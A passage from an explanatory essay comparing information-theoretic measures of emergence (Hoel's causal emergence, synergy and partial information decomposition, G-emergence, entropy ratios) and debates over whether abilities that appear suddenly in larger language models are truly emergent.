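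Hoel concedes in the primer that nobody has proved effective information is the one correct measure of causation. He thinks critics should ask whether other measures show the same effect. Comolatti and Hoel (2025) test this in *Consilience in Causation* with more than a dozen measures from philosophy, psychology, statistics and other fields.

Comolatti and Hoel's main test system has 16 states in two groups of eight. Each move takes the system to a state in the other group, so the macro description always alternates between the two. They varied how random the individual moves were and how often they converged on the same state. They also chose the starting states in three ways: setting all states equally often, using the probabilities that the system settles into by itself, and setting only states close to the actual one.

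The measures showed causal emergence in some cases, especially when there was a lot of noise or convergence. The main exception was average effective information calculated with the system's own probabilities, which is ordinary mutual information. As Aaronson's argument implies, it didn't rise at the macro level. Comolatti and Hoel reply that mutual information isn't a good measure of causation because it depends on how often each state occurs, and a switch's control over a bulb shouldn't depend on how often people flip it.

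These results show that the effect doesn't depend on one formula or on setting every state equally often. But the measures are not independent witnesses. Comolatti and Hoel explain the agreement by showing that nearly all of them combine two ingredients:

- Sufficiency is the probability of the effect given the cause.
- Necessity is 1 minus the probability of the effect when something other than the cause occurs.

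One of the simplest measures, from the philosopher Ellery Eells, is the probability of the effect with the cause minus its probability without the cause. In the four-state system, state 0 leads to itself with probability 1/3. If we start from one of the other three states at random, the probability of reaching 0 is 2/9, so the causal strength is 1/3 − 2/9 = 1/9. At the macro level, A leads to A with probability 1 and B never leads to A, so the causal strength is 1.

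But these figures describe different effects. Reaching A is easier than reaching state 0, because A includes state 0 and two others. State 0 is already fully sufficient for reaching A. The macro description adds necessity, because it treats states 1 and 2 as the same cause as state 0 instead of as alternatives to it. Dewhurst and Hoel disagree about whether that makes A a stronger cause or just a more convenient description.

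### Causal Emergence 2.0

Hoel revised the theory in *Causal Emergence 2.0* (2025) and published a later version as *Quantifying emergent complexity* (2026). The new theory starts from sufficiency and necessity, or from determinism and degeneracy as their counterparts in information theory. In the second form, the score for a level of description is

CP = determinism + (1 − degeneracy) − 1 = determinism − degeneracy

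CP stands for "causal primitives". When all states are set equally often, the score equals effective information divided by log₂ n. It runs from 0 to 1, so a description no longer scores higher just because it has more states.

The revised theory also changes how groupings are chosen. Hoel compares the micro and macro rules from every starting state for five steps, and discards any grouping for which the two give different results. This removes the ambiguous grouping in the three-state example and answers that part of Eberhardt and Lee's criticism.

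The original theory picked out one best level. The new one follows a path from the micro description to coarser ones and assigns each level the amount it adds to the score. In a computer, for example, the circuits, machine code and operating system might each make a causal contribution. Hoel uses the spread of these contributions to measure what he calls emergent complexity. The macro levels no longer replace the micro level as the real cause, and Hoel considers this a better answer to the exclusion argument.

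In the four-state system, the micro score is 0.41. Grouping only states 0 and 1 raises it to 0.58, and adding state 2 to the group raises it to 1. The intermediate level therefore gets credit for 0.17 and the final one for 0.42. But there is no reason to group state 0 with state 1 first instead of with state 2.

Jansma and Hoel (2025), whose paper has the same title as Stepney and colleagues' *Engineering Emergence*, consider every possible grouping, so they don't have to choose a path. They credit each grouping with the amount by which its score exceeds the best score among the finer descriptions below it. In a five-state example, only five of the 52 groupings receive credit, and the most intuitive one receives the most. In the four-state shuffle, however, all three ways of pairing two of the random states receive a credit of 0.17. Few people would say that this system has three emergent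 levels as well as the one that contains A and B.

The method also quickly becomes impractical as the number of states grows. Eight states can be grouped in 4,140 ways, and even a three-by-three grid in the Game of Life has 512 states. Researchers who want to test gliders or flocks therefore need shortcuts for finding good groupings. Comolatti and Hoel report that researchers have used such shortcuts to find causally emergent levels in simulated flocks, so the theory seems to include one of the most popular examples of emergence.

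### The same bits on a smaller scale

The revised theory no longer depends on setting all states equally often, so it avoids Aaronson's original objection. With matching probabilities, the shuffle's score still rises from 0.41 to 0.81. But the effective information is 0.81 bits at both levels. The score doubles because we divide that amount by log₂ 4 = 2 at the micro level and by log₂ 2 = 1 at the macro level.

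The macro description therefore provides no more information about the future than the micro description does. It provides a larger share of the maximum it could provide, because it makes fewer distinctions. Shalizi and Moore's predictive efficiency is a similar ratio. Hoel wants to show that macro levels contribute more than compression does, but in this example compression accounts for the whole gain.

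Dropping the size term also makes more cases count as emergent. Hoel describes a system with two groups of four states, which moves at random among the states of whichever group it starts in. The effective information is 1 bit at both levels, so there is no emergence under the original theory. The new score rises from 1/3 for the states to 1 for the groups, and Hoel counts this as an improvement. But the same system could describe two heaps of different weights, each with four arrangements that someone shuffles at random. Weight then counts as emergent under the revised theory, although it didn't under the original when the heaps had equally many arrangements.

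An XOR gate can now qualify as well. Suppose a device stores two bits and, at each step, replaces the first with their XOR and resets the second to 0. States 00 and 11 lead to 00, and 01 and 10 lead to 10. The effective information is 1 bit out of a possible 2, so the micro score is 0.5. If we group the states by whether the two bits match, each group always leads to itself, and the score is 1. The original theory excludes this device because the effective information is 1 bit at both levels.

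Chalmers's COBOL program probably counts as emergent too, because Hoel's main example of a system with several causal levels is a computer. Jansma and Hoel also design systems with exactly one emergent level. Like Wimsatt's tests, the theory doesn't distinguish patterns that form by themselves from those an engineer put there.

The revised theory is still too narrow for reversible systems. If every state has a unique successor, the micro score is already 1 and no grouping can improve on it. The theory therefore still excludes the clock and the perfectly shuffled deck from emergence, but it also excludes every macro property of the idealised gas.

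Hoel introduces the new theory with an example about temperature. If a thermostat reads 20°C, he argues, the temperature of the room is a better cause to cite than the exact state of every particle, since many other particle states would have produced the same reading. This is sensible when the effect is a single reading. But if we treat the room and the thermostat as one reversible system and take its complete next state as the effect, each particle state is necessary for the one that follows it, and the temperature no longer has an advantage.

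Hoel answers that complete certainty about causes and effects might exist only in a model of the entire universe. Nobody could intervene on such a model from outside, so he thinks causation would no longer apply to it. Scientists' models cover smaller systems, which outside influences disturb. For instance, the atoms of a gas collide with the walls of its container, and the effects of these collisions look random if the model leaves out the atoms in the walls. The gas's temperature could then be causally emergent, but it wouldn't be if the model also included the walls and everything that affects them.

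## Is it emergent when the parts jointly carry information that none carries alone?

Hoel's theory compares a macro description with a complete micro description, while the rival theory of causal emergence compares the whole with its parts taken one at a time. The rival theory relies on how two things together can carry information that neither carries alone, as two tossed coins together show whether they match.

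Information theorists call this synergy. Mediano, Rosas and colleagues (2022), in *Greater than the parts*, explain it using our two eyes. Colour is redundant information, because we still have it when we close either eye. Depth is synergistic to the extent that we perceive it only by combining the two views. Information is unique when only one source provides it, as when something is so far to the left that only the left eye can see it.

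### Dividing the information about a target

Suppose that two bits, X₁ and X₂, give information about a target Y. A method called partial information decomposition, which Paul Williams and Randall Beer proposed in 2010, divides up the mutual information as follows:

I(X₁;Y) = redundant + unique to X₁

I(X₂;Y) = redundant + unique to X₂

I(X₁,X₂;Y) = redundant + unique to X₁ + unique to X₂ + synergistic

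If X₁ and X₂ are fair and independent (except in the second row), four simple targets give these results:

| Target | Bits from X₁ alone | Bits from X₂ alone | Bits from both | Kind of information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Y copies X₁ | 1 | 0 | 1 | Unique |
| X₁ and X₂ are always equal, and Y copies them | 1 | 1 | 1 | Redundant |
| Y is the XOR of X₁ and X₂ | 0 | 0 | 1 | Synergistic |
| Y is 1 only if both are 1 (AND) | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.81 | Mixed |

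XOR is the purest case of synergy. The AND gate is less clear, because the three equations have four unknowns, so we can conclude only that the synergy is 0.19 bits plus the redundancy. If we say that independent inputs can't share information, the redundancy is zero and the synergy is 0.19 bits. If we instead take the redundancy to be the smaller of the two inputs' separate contributions, the redundancy is 0.31 bits and the synergy is 0.5 bits. Researchers use both conventions.

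### A whole that predicts more than any part

*Reconciling emergences* (Rosas, Mediano and colleagues, 2020) takes the system's own future as the target. A macro variable V that depends only on the present state of the parts is causally emergent if it gives information about the system's future that no single part gives. A stricter version, emergence of order k, requires that no group of k or fewer parts gives this information. A causally emergent V exists exactly when the parts carry synergistic information about the system's future.

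Mediano and colleagues argue that this reconciles dependence with autonomy, because V depends on the parts at each moment but predicts later moments better than the parts do when taken separately. It does reconcile them, but only modestly, since anyone who knows all the parts at once can work out V and predict just as well. Kim's exclusion argument concerned the complete physical state, so this theory doesn't address it. Rosas and colleagues say that their theory is about predictive power and is not related to Chalmers's strong emergence.

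Measuring synergy directly is impractical in large systems, so they offer a simpler test:

Ψ = I(V now; V later) − the sum over all parts of I(part now; V later)

If every piece of information that V gives about its own future were also available from some single part, the sum would include each piece at least once and so be at least as large as the first term. So if Ψ is positive, V must give information that no part gives alone. This holds however one defines redundancy.

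### Ten bits and ten spins

One example is a system of ten bits that change at random at every step, except that their parity (whether the number of 1s is odd or even) stays the same. The present parity gives 1 bit of information about the later parity, and any one of the ten bits alone gives none. Ψ is therefore 1 − 0 = 1 bit, and the parity is causally emergent. Any nine of the ten bits together also give no information about the later parity, so the parity is emergent of order nine, the highest order possible with ten parts.

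Suppose ten spins, the tiny magnets of the Ising model, all point up or all point down, with equal probability, and never flip. Their common direction gives 1 bit about its own future, but so does each spin, so Ψ is 1 − 10 = −9 bits. The test can't detect the order in a magnet because the sum counts the same bit ten times.

A negative Ψ doesn't rule out emergence. If we treat the ten bits and the ten spins as one system, and let V record both the parity and the direction, V gives 2 bits of information about its own future. Ψ is then 2 − 10 = −8, even though the parity is as emergent as before.

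For the ten spins alone, however, the definition implies that a perfectly ordered magnet is not causally emergent. Rosas and colleagues prove that V can't be emergent if a single part is enough to determine it, and one spin is enough to determine the direction. They warn that applying the theory to real magnets may not be straightforward, because different rules for how the spins change can lead to the same equilibrium and give different results.

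### The heap passes

The test is also too broad. Take two stones, each equally likely to weigh 1 or 2 kg. If their weights stay the same overnight, today's total gives 1.5 bits of information about tomorrow's total, and each stone's weight gives 0.5 bits. These figures are the same as for the number of heads on two coins. Ψ is 1.5 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.5 bits, so by this test the weight of the heap is causally emergent. For ten such stones, Ψ is 1.94 bits, almost twice the score of the parity.

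If all ten stones in a heap always have the same weight, either 1 kg or 2 kg, Ψ changes to −9, as it was for the aligned spins. Whether weight passes the test therefore depends on how similar the stones are, which has nothing to do with why people call weight a resultant property.

A defender could reply that no single stone reveals the total, but the same is true of almost any sum. Wimsatt's tests exclude sums because rearranging or regrouping the parts doesn't change the total, whereas this theory has no such condition.

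The theory excludes noise, because nothing about pure noise predicts its future. But it includes the XOR gate that Chalmers dismissed, and Mediano and colleagues use an XOR as an example of an emergent feature.

Mediano and colleagues also discuss the objection that the result depends on how someone divides the system into parts. For example, we can record two coins by writing down how each one landed, or by writing down how the first landed and whether the two match. Both records contain the same information. In the first, we need both entries to know whether the coins match. In the second, we need only one entry to know that, but we need both to know how the second coin landed. Mediano and colleagues reply that a theory about parts and wholes ought to give different results for different parts. This is reasonable for a flock, where everyone agrees that the parts are birds, but less helpful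 for recordings of brain activity from the scalp, where each electrode picks up a mixture of sources.

### Gliders, birds and monkeys

Rosas and colleagues tried the test on three systems. The first was the Game of Life, on a 15-by-15 grid of cells. Each trial started with two moving or stationary patterns of known types facing each other, with their types and positions chosen at random, and ran for 1,000 steps, long enough for the grid to settle. V recorded which types of pattern were present. It carried 0.99 bits of information about its own later value, and Ψ was 0.58 bits, so the types were causally emergent. V carried at most 0.009 bits about the later state of any single cell.

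This agrees with the common view that gliders are emergent. But the comparison was with single cells, and a glider has five. One cell naturally reveals little about which pattern it belongs to, especially when the pattern could be anywhere. A test against groups of five or more cells would be more convincing.

The second system was a simulated flock of ten birds following Reynolds's rules, with the flock's centre of mass as V. The researchers varied how strongly the birds avoided one another. Ψ was positive only at intermediate strengths. With strong avoidance, the birds scattered, and the centre's position was a poor predictor of where it would be later. With no avoidance, they circled together and the centre was highly predictable, but the individual birds carried so much overlapping information that Ψ was negative.

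The third used recordings from 64 electrodes on the left side of the brains of Japanese macaques reaching for things. Rosas and colleagues trained a program to estimate the position of a monkey's wrist from the recordings, and used the estimate as V. The actual position can't serve as V because it depends on brain activity that the electrodes missed. Ψ was 1.275 for predictions 8 milliseconds ahead, and it stayed positive up to about 0.2 seconds. It was significantly lower when they trained the program on wrist positions shuffled in time, so the smoothness of the signals alone doesn't explain the result.

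They present this as a first step towards studying how mind emerges from matter. They found that an estimate combining many electrodes predicts its own future better than the separate electrodes do. Mediano and colleagues report later work with human brain scans, in which synergy between pairs of regions was greatest in areas that combine information from several senses. They also report that patients who had lost consciousness through brain injury had less integrated information, a related measure. These findings may be evidence about what consciousness requires, but V in such studies is always a feature of brain activity, so they can't show that experience itself is emergent.

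### Counting shared information once

In January 2026, Sas, Rosas and colleagues, in *Improved estimators of causal emergence for large systems*, addressed the double counting. Information that all n parts share appears n times in the sum, so their first correction adds it back n − 1 times:

corrected Ψ = Ψ + (n − 1) × information shared by all n parts

Further corrections do the same for information shared by smaller groups, while making sure not to add anything back twice.

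For the ten aligned spins, the corrected value is −9 + 9 × 1 = 0, which agrees with the definition. Now suppose a less orderly magnet has nine spins, and at each step each spin takes the direction of the previous majority with a probability of 90%, and the opposite direction otherwise. The majority's direction gives 0.99 bits about the next majority, and a single spin gives 0.53. The original Ψ is about −3.8, but the corrected value is about 0.46 if we count each spin's 0.53 bits as shared. So the corrected measure counts the magnet's order as emergent as long as the order isn't perfect, which is an odd condition.

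Sas and colleagues reran the simulated flock 20 times at each of three strengths of avoidance. They also analysed films of six schools of ten ayu, a Japanese fish, swimming in a tank. These are the average values:

| System | Original Ψ | After the first correction |
|---|---|---|
| Flock, no avoidance | −1.39 | 0.66 |
| Flock, moderate avoidance | 0.63 | 0.78 |
| Flock, strong avoidance | 0.34 | almost unchanged |
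| Schools of fish | −0.01 | 0.98 |

The correction made a large difference where the animals moved most alike. With all corrections applied, the flock without avoidance had the highest score, so the peak at moderate avoidance was partly due to double counting. In the fish, Sas and colleagues found no sign of what the theory calls downward causation, in which V predicts a particular part better than the separate parts do. They take this to suggest there is none, but a negative value of that measure is as inconclusive as a negative Ψ.

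The corrections require a definition of redundancy, which the original test avoided. Sas and colleagues use the smallest amount of information that any one part gives, because it is easy to calculate and behaves much like other definitions in many systems. But it can treat equal amounts of different information as the same information. The two stones have unrelated weights, yet under this definition they share 0.5 bits, which raises the heap's score from 0.5 to 1 bit. The correction that makes the test less narrow for magnets and flocks therefore also raises the score of a case the test should exclude.

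### Predicted by the parts and by itself

The neuroscientist Anil Seth had proposed another measure, G-emergence, in *Measuring emergence via nonlinear Granger causality* (2008). The "G" stands for Granger causality: one variable Granger-causes another if its past improves predictions of the other beyond what the other's own past allows. A macro variable is G-emergent if it meets two conditions:

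- The past of the parts improves predictions of the macro variable.
- The macro variable's own past improves predictions that already use the past of the parts.

Seth explains in *Measuring autonomy and emergence via Granger causality* (2010) that he requires both because an emergent process should depend on its underlying causes and also be autonomous from them. These are Bedau's two hallmarks. The measure multiplies the strengths of the two effects, so it is zero if either is missing. Yuan and colleagues report that when Seth applied it to a simulated flock, it rose as the birds' tendency to stay together grew stronger.

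The second condition can't hold if we know the parts completely. The birds' past positions determine the past positions of the flock's centre, so knowing the centre's past can't improve a prediction that already makes the best use of the birds' positions, and G-emergence is zero. It can be positive only if the data are incomplete or the prediction method doesn't make full use of them. Yuan and colleagues note that the result depends on the regression method.

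The ten bits with constant parity fail the test with either kind of method. A method that can detect parity can predict it from the bits alone, so the parity's own past adds nothing. With a method that only adds up the separate effects of the bits, the bits don't help predict the parity, so the first condition fails.

Rosas and colleagues also object that a macro variable can meet the second condition even if its past alone doesn't help predict its future. For example, suppose a lamp switches between on and off whenever a tossed coin lands heads. We can predict the lamp's next state if we know both its current state and how the coin landed, but not if we know only one of them. Adding either one improves a prediction based on the other, so the lamp is G-emergent from the coin. Few people would call the lamp emergent, and the coin isn't part of it. The 2020 theory avoids this problem by requiring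 V to depend only on the present state of the parts.

### Emergence as unpredictability

Gershenson and Fernández (2012), in *Complexity and Information*, start from the idea that emergence is new information that a process produces. They define it as a ratio:

E = information out / information in

Information here means entropy. If the input is random, E is the entropy of the output, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. A sequence that never changes scores 0, and a series of fair coin tosses scores 1.

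A later chapter, *Information Measures of Complexity, Emergence, Self-organization, Homeostasis, and Autopoiesis*, defends the use of entropy by citing the axioms from which Claude Shannon derived it. Under one of these axioms, the measure should increase with the number of equally likely states. The chapter argues that this suits emergence, because when a process gains possible states, we need more information to know which one it is in.

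That step is hard to accept. Heating a magnet until its atoms point in random directions gives them far more possible arrangements. By this reasoning, heating increases emergence, even though it destroys the alignment that people call emergent.

The same thing happens with cellular automata. Gershenson and Fernández started several from a single black cell. Rule 0 erases the cell at once and has the lowest emergence. Rule 110 produces moving patterns on a regular background and scores higher. Rule 30, which looks random, has the highest emergence.

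Gershenson and Fernández recommend measuring at several scales, because the result can depend on how many digits of a sequence we read at a time. The sequence 10101010 scores 1 if we read single digits, since half are 1s, but 0 if we read pairs, since every pair is 10. Measuring at several scales therefore rules out regular patterns that look random at one scale. But a long random sequence scores close to 1 at every scale, so noise still scores highest.

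They accept that the results might seem counterintuitive, because their definition makes emergence the opposite of self-organisation, which they define as 1 − E. Their answer is that the most interesting systems have a high value of a third quantity, complexity. For a sequence of bits it is

C = 4 × E × (1 − E)

This measure is 0 for both a constant sequence and pure noise, and reaches its maximum of 1 when E is ½. It is a sensible way to pick out systems between order and chaos, but it gives most of what people call emergent a different name.

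Moez Mnif and Christian Müller-Schloer, whose measure Yuan and colleagues describe, use entropy in the opposite way. They define emergence as the fall in entropy as a system organises itself, after correcting for any change in the description of the system. If ten spins start in random directions and end up aligned, their entropy falls from 10 bits to 1. Their measure is then 9 bits, 90% of the maximum, while Gershenson and Fernández's ratio is 1/10. The measure based on lost entropy agrees better with intuition about magnets, but not about cards, since sorting a shuffled deck reduces its entropy from about 226 bits to zero, the largest fall possible.

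### Synergy under experimental control

Redundancy causes problems for the 2020 test because the parts of a system often resemble one another. In May 2026, Yang, Wang and Zhang avoided this problem in *Partial Effective Information Decomposition for Synergistic Causality* by dividing up effective information instead. When an experimenter sets every state of the system equally often, the parts vary independently, so under the paper's definitions they have no redundant information. The synergy is then the effective information of the whole minus the sum for the separate parts. They prove that this difference is never negative in systems with discrete states.

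This handles the difficult cases better. If ten spins each keep whatever direction the experimenter gives them, the whole carries 10 bits about the next state and each spin carries 1, so the synergy is zero. If three spins all adopt the direction of the majority, the whole carries 1 bit and each spin carries 0.19, leaving 0.43 bits of synergy. The measure therefore distinguishes spins that influence one another from spins that are only aligned by chance. The two stones have 2 − 1 − 1 = 0 bits of synergy, but they again have 0.5 bits if the target is only their total weight. The XOR gate still has one bit of synergy.

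The method requires a model in which every part can take every possible value. Yang and colleagues applied it to a neural network trained to forecast ozone in Hangzhou. They caution that the results describe how the network responds, not how the atmosphere works.

Yang and colleagues also use a small network to show how synergy relates to Hoel's causal emergence. The network has six bits in three pairs, A, B and C. A pair is active if at least one of its bits is 1. At each step, A becomes active if B was active, B if C was, and C if A was. Which bit of an active pair becomes 1 depends on the remaining pair. The six bits have 2.43 bits of effective information, of which 0.57 are synergistic. If we describe each pair only as active or inactive, the effective information rises to 3 bits and no synergy remains. They say that this coarse-graining absorbs the synergy into the macro variables. In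 this example, the gain of 0.57 bits equals the lost synergy.

Other systems have only synergy or only causal emergence. The ten bits with constant parity have 1 bit of synergy, but grouping their states by parity leaves the effective information at 1 bit, so there is no causal emergence in Hoel's original sense. Two independent copies of the four-state shuffle, in which three states mix at random and the fourth stays put, have no synergy because neither copy affects the other. But grouping the three random states in each copy raises the total effective information from 1.62 to 2 bits, which is causal emergence under Hoel's theory.

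## Do abilities that appear suddenly in larger AI models count as emergent?

Measures such as synergy and effective information compare descriptions of a system whose size and conditions stay the same. Another way to look for emergence is to change the temperature or add parts, and see whether the whole suddenly behaves differently. Physicists often associate emergence with such changes. In 2022, researchers adopted a similar criterion for large language models, which are AI systems that learn to predict the next piece of a text. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lacked it and larger ones had it.

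### Magnets, networks and a warning light

The formula for the two-dimensional Ising model gives a magnet a magnetisation of zero at kT = 2.27J and 0.61 at kT = 2.26J, less than half a percent cooler. The magnetisation passes through every value in between, so it doesn't strictly jump, but its curve is infinitely steep where it leaves zero. McKenzie calls such transitions continuous, unlike boiling.

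Random networks have a similar threshold, which the mathematicians Paul Erdős and Alfréd Rényi discovered around 1960. Suppose we join pairs of points at random in a very large set, so that each point has c links on average. While c is below 1, even the largest cluster of connected points contains a negligible share of them. When c is above 1, a giant cluster forms. If it contains a share S of the points, a point lies outside it only if none of that point's links leads into it, which has a probability of e^(−cS). So S = 1 − e^(−cS), which gives S = 0.18 for c = 1.1, 0.58 for c = 1.5 and 0.80 for c = 2. Raising c from 1 to 1.5 therefore connects most of the points, although the added links are no different from the earlier ones.

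Emergence doesn't require a sudden change. Fluid dynamics can predict what a fluid will do from bulk quantities such as mass and pressure, without tracking the position and momentum of every particle. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) counts these quantities as emergent for that reason, whether or not anything about the fluid changes abruptly.

A sudden change isn't enough to make an ability emergent. Suppose we pile one-kilogram stones on a platform with a warning light that comes on at 1,000 kg. Every stone adds the same weight, but if we record only the light, we see a sudden change at the thousandth stone. Yet weight is the standard example of a property that isn't emergent. Similarly, a student whose score rises by one point a week goes from failing to passing in a single week. Krakauer and colleagues give the example of a program that works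 only once its last part is written. Its performance jumps, but they don't consider the jump emergent.

### A definition from 2022

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) introduced the definition that most AI researchers still use. An ability is emergent if it is absent in smaller models, present in larger ones, and could not have been predicted by extrapolating from the smaller ones. On a graph, performance stays close to random guessing up to a certain model size and then rises well above that level. The paper measures size mainly by the amount of computation used in training, or by the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network).

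Three-digit addition is one of the best-known examples of an ability that appears suddenly in larger models. According to a survey by Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, a model with 6 billion parameters got 1% of sums right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%.

Wei and colleagues also describe a test called Word in Context, in which a model must judge whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest version of GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, did no better than chance. GPT-3's developers suggested that its design or training method might be the reason. But PaLM, a later model with much the same design, did beat chance, though only at its 540-billion-parameter size.

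This definition compares models of different sizes, not a whole with its parts. A model with 175 billion parameters isn't made of models with 6 billion. That isn't necessarily a mistake, since Anderson's series of molecules, from ammonia to sugar, also compares systems of different sizes. Wei and colleagues cite his essay as the root of their idea. But comparing sizes makes the threshold depend on how we measure size. The models Gopher, with 280 billion parameters, and Chinchilla, with 70 billion, both began to do well on MMLU, a large set of exam questions, after about the same amount of training computation. Wei and colleagues accept that the threshold isn't a fixed property of the ability.

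Krakauer and colleagues see an important difference between language models and physical systems. The temperature of a magnet is a single number, while the "scale" of a language model combines billions of parameters and a vast collection of text.

### Getting all five tokens right

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argue that the jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. A language model writes its answer as a series of tokens, which can be words, parts of words or digits. Suppose an answer has five tokens and the model gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others. A test that gives credit only for a perfect answer then gives an average score of p⁵:

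| Chance of getting each token right | Chance of getting all five right | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3% | 2.5 |
| 0.9 | 59% | 0.5 |
| 0.99 | 95% | 0.05 |

If the chance of getting each token right rises steadily as models grow, the share of answers with every token right will stay low over a wide range of sizes and then climb quickly. Schaeffer and colleagues admit that tokens aren't independent, but say that treating them as if they were reproduces the shape of the published graphs.

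"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested whether sudden jumps in ability depend on how answers are scored, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition on models from the GPT-3 family. When only perfect answers counted, the models seemed to improve suddenly as they got larger. When the same answers were scored by how many tokens would have to change to correct them, the improvement was smooth. Smaller models that had seemed to score zero were also doing slightly better than chance. A model that gets one question in 1,000 right will score zero on a 100-question test about 90% of the time, so a short test can miss a weak ability.

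Schaeffer and colleagues then looked at claimed emergent abilities in BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests. Over 92% of the claims relied on one of two scoring methods. One gives credit only for an exact match, and the other only if the model gives the correct option the highest probability. They also created "emergent abilities" in image-processing networks by choosing a strict enough scoring method, much as our warning light created a sudden change in the heap.

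Wei and colleagues had already warned that exact-match scoring can hide gradual progress. But they considered this an incomplete explanation, partly because it doesn't account for why the quality of intermediate steps would suddenly rise above chance.

Counting wrong tokens has its own problems. Berti and colleagues give the sum 4237 + 5487 = 9724. A model that answers 2724 has only one digit wrong, but its answer is off by 7,000. Wu and Lo (2024), in *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, found that on a word-unscrambling task, this kind of score didn't distinguish well between easy and hard questions. It also wasn't closely related to the number of exact matches, which is usually what people want to know. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) similarly argues that the choice of score raises both a mathematical question and the question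 of what counts as mastering a task.

Both scores coarse-grain the same answers, since each gives many different answers the same value. As with the two coins, changing the coarse-graining changes the result but not the system. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore show that a jump in exact matches isn't good evidence of a sudden change inside the model. They don't show that the jump is an illusion, because the larger models do give far more correct answers.

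### Jumps that survive a change of axes

Cho's blog post *Defining emergence* builds this dependence on measurement into two definitions. "Weak" emergence requires a point on one chosen graph where the curve is clearly steeper than anywhere else. "Strong" emergence requires such a point to remain when we transform both axes in many reasonable ways. Cho suggests allowing every transformation that preserves order, such as taking logarithms. These uses of "weak" and "strong" are unrelated to Bedau's and Chalmers's.

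Requiring a sudden rise to stay sudden however we stretch the axes seems too strict, because we can turn any continuously rising curve into a straight line by stretching one axis unevenly. Stretching doesn't remove the boundary in a magnet, whose magnetisation is exactly zero above the critical temperature and nonzero below it. Schaeffer and colleagues' formula has no such boundary, because the chance of a perfect answer may be tiny but is never exactly zero.

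Comparing language models with magnets is slightly unfair, because only an infinite magnet has a perfectly sharp boundary and every language model is finite. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore defines emergence for a whole sequence of models and a specified measurement. We can then ask what the measurement approaches as the models grow, and how quickly.

Other researchers looked for jumps that continuous scores don't remove. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du and colleagues (2024) plotted performance against training loss instead of model size. Training loss measures how badly a model predicts text. On two sets of exam questions, models started to improve only once their loss fell below a certain value. The researchers found the same pattern when they used a continuous score, the probability that the models gave to the correct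 answer. They proposed calling an ability emergent if it is absent in models with higher loss and present in models with lower loss.

This definition allows a fairer comparison between a small model trained for a long time and a large model trained briefly. But loss doesn't always determine ability. Berti and colleagues describe an experiment by Elhady and colleagues, who continued training two copies of the same 7-billion-parameter model on Basque text, mixing in some English for only one of them. The two copies became almost equally good at predicting Basque, but only the copy trained with some English improved suddenly on exam questions.

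Berti and colleagues also report on work by Gu and colleagues, who trained models on ordinary web text mixed with invented biographies. When the biographies made up too small a share of the text, a model learned almost nothing from them, even after seeing each fact thousands of times. Past a certain share or model size, it suddenly started to learn them, and the change also showed in its loss. Gu and colleagues attribute this to limited capacity. They argue that a model learns whatever reduces its loss most, so it learns the biographies only once they are common enough or it has capacity left over.

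### One model at each size

Most graphs of emergent abilities show a single model at each size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of small models at each size to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. Models of the same size differed only in random choices such as their starting parameters. At many sizes, the models fell into two clusters, one that did well and one that failed almost completely. The clusters remained when the researchers used a continuous score.

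As the models grew, the share of them that succeeded rose gradually. Suppose successful models score 90% and the others score zero. If that share rises from 40% at one size to 60% at the next, the average score rises from 36% to 54%, but the most common score jumps from zero to 90%. A researcher who trains only one model at each size could see a sudden jump, steady improvement or even a decline.

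Zhao and colleagues found a similar split in real language models. They reset part of a model with half a billion parameters in 80 ways and retrained the copies on mixtures of news and exam questions. With one mixture, some copies got almost nothing right because they didn't follow the multiple-choice format, while the others scored at least as well as random guessing. A model three times as large learned the format every time.

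These results count against both sides. Schaeffer and colleagues' argument doesn't explain why models of the same size form two clusters under a continuous score. Wei and colleagues' threshold may partly reflect luck. Zhao and colleagues did find that no model below a certain size could manage the longer sums, but success became the most common result only at larger sizes.

Sun and Wang, as summarised by Berti and colleagues, analysed thousands of models on twelve tests and found no sharp jumps. But this doesn't rule out jumps in individual models, because averaging the results of models that improve suddenly at different sizes produces a smooth curve.

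A sudden jump in overall score can also come from smooth trends on different kinds of question. Wu and Lo sorted questions by difficulty and found that as models grew, they at first got better at easy questions and worse at hard ones, then worse at easy questions and better at hard ones. These trends cancelled out, so the overall score stayed flat. Past a certain size, models improved on both kinds of question and the overall score rose sharply.

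### Predicting an ability in advance

Unpredictability is part of Wei and colleagues' account, but researchers have since started to predict some of these jumps. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes a method that Snell and colleagues developed in 2024. Extra training on a task makes the ability appear in less capable models than it otherwise would. Snell and colleagues measure how this shift depends on the amount of extra training, then estimate when the ability will appear without any. Using only small models, they predicted whether an ability would be present in models trained with up to four times as much computation. Wu and Lo forecast by fitting separate curves to easy and hard questions, but advise against relying on any single method.

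If an emergent ability must be unpredictable from smaller models, an ability can stop being emergent when forecasting methods improve, even if the model stays the same. Lewes accepted that water could stop being emergent in the same way. A simpler description would be that some sudden improvements are hard to predict and researchers are getting better at predicting them.

### What changes inside the model

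A sudden improvement would be more like the change in a magnet if the network's internal organisation changed at the same time. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues found evidence of this in small language models (*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, 2026). They studied attention heads, the components that determine which earlier tokens a model uses to predict the next one.

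Researchers tested models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten training runs for each size. One task was to continue a sequence by repeating what had followed the same token earlier. Some of the smaller models never learned it, and the rest learned it suddenly, at different points in training. The improvement came when certain attention heads began to attend to the previous token or to the token that the model needed to copy.

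Baherwani and colleagues tested whether these attention patterns caused the improvement by copying them from a version of a model saved just after the jump into a version saved just before it. Replacing the patterns of 16 heads produced most of the improvement. The earlier version therefore lacked little besides these patterns.

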